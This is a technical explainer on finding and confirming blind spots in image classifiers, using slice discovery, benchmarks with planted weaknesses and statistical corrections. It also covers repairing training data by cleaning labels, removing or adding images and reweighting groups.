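Hospitals often store information about an X-ray that is hard to recover from an image embedding. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use this information. It joins embeddings of the radiologist's report and the file's metadata to the image embedding.

They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 chest X-rays at a time and tested it on 300, of which 60 belonged to a planted weak group. The first weakness linked medical devices to the absence of a collapsed lung. For the second, only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart were side views. For the third, they flipped 30% of the labels on frontal views that showed an abnormality. The table gives average precision at 10 over 100 repetitions. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have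 the planted property.

| Embedding | Linked cue | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline without groups | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata alone worked best for the rare side views because it records the angle of the X-ray. With the flipped labels, metadata alone gave no valid group in more than half of the repetitions. The flipped labels had also caused errors on healthy patients, which outnumbered the 60 images in the planted group. When the team raised that group's share from 20% to 30% of the test images, every embedding did better.

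The figures also make the search look easier than it would be in practice. In each repetition, the method returned up to five groups, and the team reported the one with the highest precision. Picking that group requires knowing the planted weakness. A developer, who wouldn't know the weakness in advance, would have to examine every group returned.

The team described each group with words that were more frequent in the reports and metadata of its errors than in those of correct predictions for the same class. For the linked cue, the words included "tube" and "line". For the wrong labels, where the weak group was frontal views, the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines usually take X-rays from the front, so the word was related to the weakness but didn't name it, and a developer who took it literally might have looked for a fault in the machines.

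### Searching with output probabilities alone

*UNBOX* describes a method for networks that outsiders can query but not inspect. It requires no weights, training images or labelled test images, only the probability that the network gives to each class:

1. An image generator makes a picture from a short text prompt.
2. The network under test returns its probability for the chosen class.
3. A language model learns whether the probability rose or fell and how far it still has to go, and suggests a change to the prompt.
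4. A second language model call applies the change, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times.

The program looks for spurious cues by captioning the generated pictures that the network classifies with high confidence and finding the properties that appear most often. On Waterbirds, it found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 often predicted "snorkel" from water, waves or sea animals alone. The researchers also tested ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network.

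These words describe what raises a class probability, which may not match a group of errors. Without labelled images, the program can't measure an error rate, so the researchers tested the words indirectly by using them to retrain a classifier. They used CLIP to compare each training image with the words for both classes and marked the images that fitted the opposite class better, such as a waterbird with a branch. They then retrained the classifier with a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The table gives the published results for this and other approaches.

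| Source of the groups | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 93.1% | 89.2% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% |

The 88.6% is close to what the true group labels achieve, so the words were accurate enough for this purpose. The search for words works without the training images, but the retraining uses all of them, and someone who can only query a network could not do it. The paper doesn't state whether the 88.6% comes from the ResNet-50 or the transformer.

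Small differences between the methods in this table mean little. When the GH-ESD team ran LADDER's retraining on Waterbirds ten times with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy averaged 89.6% instead of 92.4%. LADDER's original code uses one fixed seed.

UNBOX is also slow. A step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 GPUs, so a full search of 1,000 steps takes more than four hours per class. It can fail when a cue is hard to put into words. For example, many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys have dense foliage with subtle textures in the background. Changes to the prompt barely affected the network's probability for that class, and the search went back and forth without settling on a description.

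## Testing whether discovered blind spots are real

The groups that a slice discovery method returns are hard to verify because nobody has a complete list of a trained network's blind spots. A high error rate doesn't show that a group is a real blind spot, since ten misclassified images picked at random have an error rate of 100% and may have nothing in common. Researchers have therefore planted blind spots in networks to see whether a method finds them, or asked people to interpret the groups and then tested those interpretations.

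Planting blind spots in a network doesn't show whether every discovered blind spot is real, because the trained network may also have some that nobody planted. To find them all, someone would have to check every coherent group of images in the dataset.

### Networks with known blind spots

Plumb and colleagues largely avoid this problem with their SpotCheck benchmark, whose artificial pictures contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. They define a blind spot formally as a coherent set of images $\Psi$ on which the network $f$ does much worse than on the rest of the dataset $D$:

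$$p(f,\Psi) \ll p(f,\,D\setminus\Psi)$$

Here $p$ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. In each SpotCheck dataset, six to eight properties of the pictures vary, such as the colour of the circle, and the network decides whether each picture contains a square. A blind spot might be all pictures with text and a striped orange square on a speckled background. The team trained 100 ResNet-18s with one to three blind spots each, by mislabelling every training image in them. The networks were right on 99% of images outside the blind spots and on almost none inside, so few images could belong to unplanned blind spots.

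A returned group belongs to a true blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blind spot. A method has found a true blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't belong to any true blind spot.

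For example, suppose a network has two blind spots, A and B, with 100 images each, and a method returns four groups.

| Group | Images from A | Images from B | Other images | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 | B |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 0 | neither |

Groups 1 and 2 contain 85 of the 100 images in A, so the method has found A. Group 3 contains only 18 images from B, so the method has missed B. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/4. The network fails on every image in group 4, but the group still counts as a false discovery because a person looking at it would struggle to describe either blind spot.

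The table gives the average results. The Barlow method divides images with a decision tree, using features from an adversarially trained network. The last column comes from networks trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people".

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
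|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On photographs, even the best method found fewer than half of the planted blind spots, although the team had lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The team couldn't compute false discovery rates for photographs, because networks trained on them probably have blind spots that nobody planted. The low false discovery rates on SpotCheck somewhat understate the methods' errors, because they exclude networks on which a method found nothing and count only the top-ranked groups that the method needed to reach its discovery rate.

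The team had tuned each method's main setting on 20 other SpotCheck networks. A developer who doesn't know the blind spots can't tune the setting this way. For Spotlight, the setting is the minimum share of the images that a region must cover. In the tuning runs, Spotlight found 88% of the blind spots with a minimum of 1% or 2%, but only 49% with a minimum of 0.5% and 48% with a minimum of 4%.

Every method's discovery rate fell as the number of blind spots rose from one to three, and false discoveries became more common. The discovery rate generally fell on COCO too. Tests with a single planted weakness per network, like those in the original Domino evaluation, therefore overstate how well the methods work. Performance drops mainly because the methods merge blind spots, as in group 4 above. Of the images in blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% on average ended up in merged groups. Plumb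 and colleagues inspected ten networks where PlaneSpot had merged heavily. In eight of them, the blind spots were clearly separate in its two-dimensional map, but the clustering step merged them.

SpotCheck covers only blind spots caused by mislabelled training images. When the team instead left a blind spot's images out of the training set, none of 50 networks developed the intended blind spot. With 30% of the labels flipped, only 5 of 50 did. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the methods find blind spots caused by missing images, or by a cue like fur colour in the white dogs example.

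### What precision at k leaves out

Most other comparisons use precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ images in a returned group that belong to the true blind spot. Suppose a network fails on 200 photographs of cows on beaches, and nine of a method's top ten images are among them, giving a precision at 10 of 0.9. If the method returns only those ten images, it has found 9 of the 200, or 4.5%. Those nine might all show brown cows at sunset, and a developer could conclude that the problem is the light.

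Plumb and colleagues point out examples of this in the Domino paper. When the planted group was people wearing glasses, the returned images showed men wearing glasses, and when it was smiling people, the images showed smiling women. A developer could wrongly conclude that the network treats men and women differently.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, say researchers often avoid measuring recall, the share of the true group or groups that a method finds, because it depends heavily on how the tester matches groups. For example, one method may return "zebras" where another returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people".

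Precision at $k$ also doesn't account for how many useless groups a developer has to read. The tag-combining method from *HiBug2* (2025), which came second to GH-ESD on object detectors, returned 3,666 groups in that comparison. A language model judged only 36% of them relevant to any known weakness, leaving about 2,300 irrelevant ones. GH-ESD returned 102 groups, of which the model judged 74% relevant. The same model had helped write GH-ESD's descriptions, so the comparison may favour GH-ESD.

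A score also needs a baseline. When labels were flipped in the chest X-ray tests by Liu and colleagues, image embeddings did no better than picking errors at random would have.

### What people conclude from the groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery leads people to correct conclusions. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any blind spots. For each of five classes (aeroplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they added four groups of randomly chosen errors per class.

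Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at the top 20 images in each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, they described the kind of picture on which the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each of the 60 groups.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might fit the description and selected up to 40 that did. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the class. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the selected photographs. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

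| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. About half the conclusions drawn from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, and a developer who acted on one of these might have collected training images for a problem that didn't exist.

Participants found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were no more accurate. The number of images in a group that fitted a person's description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. Many groups were probably like the earlier example of zebras with people, where a method returns only the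 few pictures that the network gets wrong. All three participants gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

The test result for any single hypothesis is imprecise. With the minimum of 15 photographs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. CLIP also tends to select photographs that are easy to classify. The network recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked as most typical. The researchers therefore used CLIP to select the photographs on both sides of the comparison. When they compared against the whole class instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but Domino still did better than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot did better than random errors.

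These results cast doubt on evaluations that rely on how coherent the groups look or how much people like them. All four participants in the *HiBug2* user study preferred the new method to its predecessor, but the study did not measure whether they reached correct conclusions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a coherence score and applies it to chest X-rays. In the group it found among ill patients, all the sampled images were frontal views. Most chest X-rays in such datasets are frontal, so this description, though easy to give, hardly narrows down where the network fails.

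*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends using slice discovery to generate hypotheses, then using a separate tool to collect all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right.

### Groups that look bad by chance

Suppose a network is right on 90% of images and its errors are random, so it has no blind spots. A program checks 1,000 groups of 20 images each. Each group has about a 1.1% chance of containing six or more errors, so the program should find around 11 groups with at least three times the usual error rate. A person shown only those 11 would probably find something that the images in each group share. Methods that use the errors to form the groups run a greater risk of finding false blind spots, because they group errors together on purpose.

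*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that groups can show high error rates by chance, especially in small samples, and compares several statistical corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of groups tested. With 1,000 groups, the threshold is 0.00005. If the model's overall error rate is 10%, a group of 20 examples then needs at least ten errors to pass. This excludes most chance findings, but it would usually miss a real blind spot of that size with an error rate of 40%.

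The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among the groups it accepts. It sorts the groups by p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance), smallest first. It then finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is at most $0.05\,i/1000$ and accepts every group up to and including that one. If 40 groups qualify, the limit for the fortieth is 0.002, and eight errors in 20 are enough to meet it. Overlapping groups complicate such corrections because their results are not independent. *FreaAI* (2021) leaves that problem open and uses the p-value only as an initial check to discard groups.

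Another safeguard is to compare the groups with random ones. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. For each cluster, they computed the AUROC, the probability that the network gives an X-ray with the disease a higher score than one without it. They then formed random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels. Over 50 repetitions, the AUROC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. The variation between clusters is therefore not all due to chance, but the random groups always varied more than half as much.

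### Checking on held-out images

The most direct remedy is to search for groups in one set of images and measure accuracy on another. For the 11 chance groups in the example, the model would have its usual error rate of 10% on new images chosen by the same rules.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) checked blind spots on new images using a simplified version of Domino. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect enlarged hearts on about 179,000 chest X-rays, formed 15 groups from 22,263 others, and assigned a further 22,281 to the same groups. They removed the true labels from Domino's formula so that it could assign the new images without using information about which predictions were wrong. With the labels, the method could have grouped the errors together again, and the check would have shown little about whether the blind spots were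 real.

Most groups had an accuracy of around 90% on the new images, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Grouping patients by recorded information such as age and sex revealed none that low. In a separate test with two planted markings, the method found groups whose accuracy matched that of the planted groups, and one that matched neither. With real X-rays, nobody could tell whether such a group was a mistake.

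The team examined such groups more closely in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). In 11 of the 15 groups, the network's accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy on the remaining images. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The table shows three of the groups. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected, and specificity is the share of other X-rays that it correctly cleared.

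| Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Group A5, positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Group A9, women with support devices, positive predictions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Group A0, men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Group A5 has the lowest accuracy, but it probably isn't a blind spot in Plumb and colleagues' sense. The method groups images partly by the network's predictions, and the network called nearly all the images in A5 positive. The group's accuracy is therefore essentially the share of those positive predictions that are correct. The overall figures imply that roughly 60% of all the network's positive predictions are correct, so A5 is about average for positive predictions. A held-out set doesn't reveal this, because its images are also grouped by prediction.

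Group A0 is more worrying, although its accuracy is above average. The network missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts in this group, but accuracy stayed high because few of these patients have the condition. A developer who ranked groups by accuracy alone would overlook A0.

The recorded information did not fully describe seven of the 15 groups. Held-out images can confirm that the network does worse on such a group, but they come from the same source as the images used in the search. Without a full description, nobody can deliberately collect similar X-rays from another hospital to check whether the weakness appears there too.

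## Using the diagnosis to change the training set

Once a developer has confirmed a weakness on new images, they can repair the training set by correcting wrong labels, removing or relabeling harmful images, collecting more images of the kind the network gets wrong, or giving the existing ones more weight in training. They then retrain at least part of the network and measure its accuracy again. Adversarial training and robustified images also change what a network learns from, but they target features that a tiny perturbation can reverse, not wrong labels or rare groups.

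### Which labels to check first

Checking every label by hand is impractical for a large dataset, so it helps to start with the labels most likely to be wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a person who checks a random tenth of the dataset finds about a tenth of the errors. With a perfect ranking, they would find all of the errors by checking the same number of labels.

Koh and Liang ranked training examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. The influence formula then has the same gradient on both sides, and the size of the result is

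$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Dividing this score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if the model had been trained without $z$. An example with a wrong label tends to score high because, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the other data don't support that label, and the model has to adjust to fit it.

For two-class logistic regression, self-influence is $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x$. The first factor is the square of the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the example's label, and the second measures how unusual the inputs are. Suppose one email has a probability of 0.9 and a second factor of 1, and another has a probability of 0.6 and a second factor of 4. The first email has the higher training loss (2.30 against 0.92), but the second has the higher self-influence (1.44 against 0.81).

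Koh and Liang tested the ranking on a spam filter, a logistic regression on the words of 4,147 emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects the wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, this worked better than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking at random. But the model was linear and the data were text, so the result doesn't establish that the ranking works for convolutional networks.

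### Wrong labels that a network has already learned

Image networks often train until they fit nearly every label, including wrong ones. Once a network has fitted a wrong label, the loss and gradient for that image are small, so its self-influence shrinks too. In the formula above, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the first factor from 0.81 to 0.0001. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) gives a similar explanation for missed label errors on CIFAR-10, where the gradients of mislabelled images can be smaller than those of correctly labelled ones.

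TracIn partly avoids this problem because it also uses copies of the network saved earlier in training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that TracIn found mislabelled CIFAR images much better than influence functions did, and that correcting the errors it found raised test accuracy more. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces these results.

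Finding wrong labels with influence functions has worked less well on larger networks. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled a fifth of the 9s in MNIST as 4s and trained a network with three convolutional layers to tell the two digits apart. They ranked the training images by their average influence on misclassified test images. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070) and only 0.40% of the correct ones (42). With a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, the scores of wrong and correct labels overlapped much more. The team computed the Hessian for the last layer only, which may have contributed to the overlap.

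Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 ImageNet images, then ranked the images by self-influence to find the wrong labels. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one, which is 0.50 for guessing. For a ResNet-18, the AUC was 0.54 with TracIn and 0.60 with TRAK. Learning how much weight to give each layer's gradients raised these to 0.61 and 0.68. The same methods did better on a vision transformer, reaching 0.84 and 0.83 with learned weights.

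A method from 2026 uses the pattern of the gradient and ignores its size. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, start from a picture of a cat with the label "dog". A network that has fitted this label produces only a tiny gradient, but the activations that shape the gradient still come from a cat. The method works in four steps:

1. For each image, take the absolute values of the gradient and divide them by their sum.
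2. Average these patterns over all images with the same label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the image's pattern, and recompute the pattern as if the image had that label.
4. Flag the image if it fits the new class better than it fitted its own.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 40.2% of which were wrong. After the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, the gradient pattern detected them with an AUC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss, the gradient's size and self-influence. On ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, the method flagged 61% of the wrong labels, and 98% of its flags were correct. The flags cover only about 25% of the images, so counting them would underestimate the number of wrong labels.

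Wrong labels were easier to find with earlier copies of these networks. After two passes through the data, the networks had fitted few of the wrong labels, and even the plain loss separated them well from the right ones. A developer who plans to look for wrong labels should therefore save a copy of the network early in training.

### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues proposed a simpler rival in *Confident Learning* (2019). It requires only predicted probabilities:

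1. Split the training set into parts. For each part, train a network on the others and record its predictions, so that no network judges a label it has trained on.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the images that carry its label. This is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these isn't the image's label, count the label as a likely error.

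The thresholds correct for the network being more confident on some classes than on others. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". A picture labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 counts as a likely error, but a picture labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.8 doesn't.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compares confident learning with TracIn's self-influence on a CLIP vision transformer. The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The last row is for confident learning applied to a logistic regression on frozen CLIP embeddings, with predictions averaged over altered copies of each image.

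| Method | 60% random errors | 30% errors, one wrong class per true class | Human errors | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 10 |
| Confident learning, whole network | 0.765 | 0.964 | 0.881 | 40 |
| Confident learning, frozen embeddings | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 2 |

TracIn did best on human errors, but it only ranks images, so Srikanth and colleagues took its cut-off from confident learning. TracIn's result in the first row therefore depends partly on a competing method. The last row is more useful to someone with a limited budget, if a good pretrained network exists for their kind of image.

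Confident learning also has limits. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) found that the method's success depends on how representative the training set is and how good the network is. On CIFAR-10, the label errors it flagged didn't match those that people recognise, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). On ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels reflect overlapping classes more than careless annotators. Cleaning ImageNet this way raised a ResNet's accuracy only moderately.

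### What cleaning the labels gains

Removing any images can change accuracy, so a fair test compares removing the flagged images with removing the same number at random. Li, Fan and colleagues made this comparison in 22 settings where roughly 5% to 60% of the labels were wrong. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in every setting, by 11.6 percentage points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number at random changed it by no more than two points. On datasets with clean labels, removing the flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so false alarms did little harm. Confident learning gave similar gains but took about 100 times as much computation.

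A developer who has some images with trustworthy labels can rank training images by their influence on those images instead of by self-influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images for reference. They removed the tenth of the training images that TracIn ranked as most harmful to the reference images, then retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.06 points when they measured harm by the loss and by 3.20 points when they measured it by the score of the correct class. Removing random images lowered accuracy. Influence functions worked best with a third measure, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any wrong class, which raised accuracy by 2.21 points. The best measure depends on the influence method, and the loss, which is the usual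 choice, was not the best for either.

Gains are smaller on real datasets with unknown errors. When Srikanth and colleagues cleaned datasets of chest X-rays and aerial images of industrial sites, accuracy on individual classes rose by up to 8%, mainly when the training sets were small.

### Relabelling instead of removing

In 2021, Kong and colleagues used influence functions to relabel harmful training examples, one of the applications that Bae and colleagues list. The influence formula shows how relabelling differs from removal. In two-class logistic regression, removing an example shifts the weights by about

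$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\,H^{-1}yx$$

Relabelling replaces the gradient for $y$ with the gradient for $-y$. The difference between the two is exactly $yx$, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so the shift is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}yx$$

Relabelling moves the weights in the same direction as removal, but without the factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$. It moves them 1.25 times as far if the model gives the new label a probability of 0.8, and 100 times as far if the model has fitted the old label and gives the new one a probability of 0.01. Relabelling can therefore repair more than removal, but it does far more damage when the old label was right.

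When there are more than two classes, the new label can also be wrong. When Li, Fan and colleagues' method proposed a label for a mislabelled image, it was correct in 39–93% of cases across 19 settings, with a median of 73%. It is safer to remove flagged images automatically and relabel only those a person has checked.

### Removing images that harm the worst group

Correctly labelled images can also cause a blind spot if they strengthen a misleading cue. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, look for the training images that do most harm to the groups on which a network does badly. They use TRAK to estimate how much each training image $i$ helps the network classify each validation image, and average the results over each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$. If $\ell_g$ is the network's average loss on the group, the training image's score is

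$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Groups with a higher loss count more. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and therefore weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training image that helps the first group by 0.4 and harms the second by 0.2 has a score of about −0.04. D3M removes every image with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest, so it would remove this image even though it helps the first group more than it harms the second.

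In one test, a network had to tell old faces from young ones in a training set where most old people were men and most young people were women. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with ordinary training and 75.6% after D3M. Balancing the groups would have required removing 30,000 of the 50,000 images. D3M could correct the network by removing about 10,000, which worked better than removing the same number at random.

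Many of the lowest-scoring images had wrong labels, such as "young" people with "gray hair", some of whom were platinum blond. Part of D3M's gain on this task may come from removing mislabeled images. When the team removed every image in the five worst combinations of age and another attribute, accuracy rose only to 68.4%, so the scores of individual images contain information that these combinations don't.

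D3M needs group labels for the validation images but not for the training images. A second version, Auto-D3M, needs neither. It groups validation images whose predictions depend on different training images from the rest of their class. On ImageNet, it separated pictures of tench (a freshwater fish) with people from those without, and removing harmful training images raised worst-group accuracy on the classes tested. But each class had only 50 test images, so the accuracy measured for a single group is imprecise. D3M also takes a lot of computation, because the team trained 100 networks, each on half of the data, to compute the scores.

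### Adding images to a blind spot

If a network fails because its training set has too few images of some kind, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Collecting at random is slow, because new images from the same source have the same proportions as the old ones. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so 1,000 more random images would include only about 12 of them, while 1,000 images from a targeted search would all be waterbirds on land.

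Filling one gap may not be enough to make the background useless as a cue. Adding waterbirds on land raises their share of the land images in the training set from about 1.6% to about 23%. But about 85% of the images on water still show waterbirds, so the background remains informative. To break the link, the developer has to add images of both rare combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

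When suitable photographs are hard to find, a program can edit existing ones or generate new ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) are recent examples. To tell whether the new images helped because of what they show, a developer should also train a network with the same number of random images added and all other settings unchanged. The retraining of Faster R-CNN on partly hidden bicycles lacked such a control because the learning rate also changed.

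### Giving rare groups more weight

Reweighting uses the existing images. The simplest version samples them so that every group appears equally often in training. Subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Just Train Twice doesn't require group labels for the training images. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the images the first misclassified.

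GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training. It aims to minimise the loss of the worst group, and gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$ that it updates as follows:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta\ell_{g'}}}$$

The network then takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The second group's weight rises to 0.52 after one step and 0.73 after ten.

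Giving images more weight has little effect once a network fits them, because their gradients are then tiny. An ordinary network fits even the rare groups in the Waterbirds training set almost perfectly, so multiplying their gradients by 20 changes little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with stronger regularization, which keeps the network from fitting every image. Subsampling can still work when a network fits every image, because it changes which images the network trains on.

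### Refitting only the last layer

Last-layer refitting (DFR) keeps the network's embedding and replaces only the final layer. It computes embeddings for a set of images with equal numbers from each group, fits new linear classifiers to those embeddings, and averages the results.

Suppose the embedding has one number for water and one for the shape of the bird, each +1 or −1, and ordinary training has given them weights of 3 and 1. A waterbird on land gets a score of $-3+1=-2$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, water appears equally often with both kinds of bird, so giving it weight doesn't help the new classifier tell them apart.

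The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Jain and colleagues report for their own method and the others.

| Method | Group labels required | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 57.9% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Auto-D3M | none | 81.0% | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 63.6% | 81.6% | 61.0% |
| Last-layer refitting | validation | 89.0% | 88.4% | 70.4% |
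| D3M | validation | 87.2% | 90.0% | 75.6% |
| Balanced sampling | training and validation | 81.2% | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 85.5% | 88.3% | 68.5% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 72.5% | 90.6% | 74.8% |

Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 27.6 points while discarding 95% of the training images. The ordinary network did worse because its training images were unbalanced, and adding more in the same proportions would not have corrected that. Last-layer refitting did best on Waterbirds partly because it trains on validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set. Its success also shows that the ordinary network's embedding already contained information about the birds themselves, and that the fault lay largely in how the last layer used that information.

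Small differences between the methods are unreliable because results depend heavily on the set-up. For example, GroupDRO scores 72.5% on Waterbirds in the table but 89.9% in another published result. UNBOX reached 88.6% with groups derived from automatically discovered words, so imperfect group labels can be good enough.

### How repairs fail

A repair can help one group at the expense of another. In the published results where GroupDRO reached 89.9%, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 91.5%, so the repaired network must misclassify some images that the ordinary one got right. Whether that is acceptable depends on which errors matter in use. Removing images with high self-influence is risky for a similar reason, because rare but correctly labelled images can also score high, as they do on Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score. Deleting them along with the mislabelled images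 can create a new blind spot while average accuracy rises. A developer should therefore compare accuracy on every known group before and after the repair.

New images can also introduce a new cue. If every added waterbird on land comes from an image generator and all the other training images come from cameras, any trace the generator leaves will predict "waterbird". The network may learn this trace even if people can't see it, since networks can learn from patterns as faint as an adversarial perturbation. It could then do well on generated waterbirds and still fail on photographs of real ones. Generating equal numbers of images for every combination of bird and background stops the trace from predicting the bird, and testing on real photographs shows whether the repair worked.

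Some faults come from how the images are prepared rather than from which images were collected. The aeroplane classifier that relied on strips of plain blue learned them from the padding used to make wide photographs square. Collecting more aeroplane photographs and padding them the same way would have strengthened the cue, while making the images square in a different way would have removed it. Other faults are specific to one trained network. To check for these, a developer can train a few more networks on the same data with different random starting weights. If only one network has the blind spot, new images are unlikely to be the right remedy, and an apparent gain after retraining may come from the new starting weights alone.
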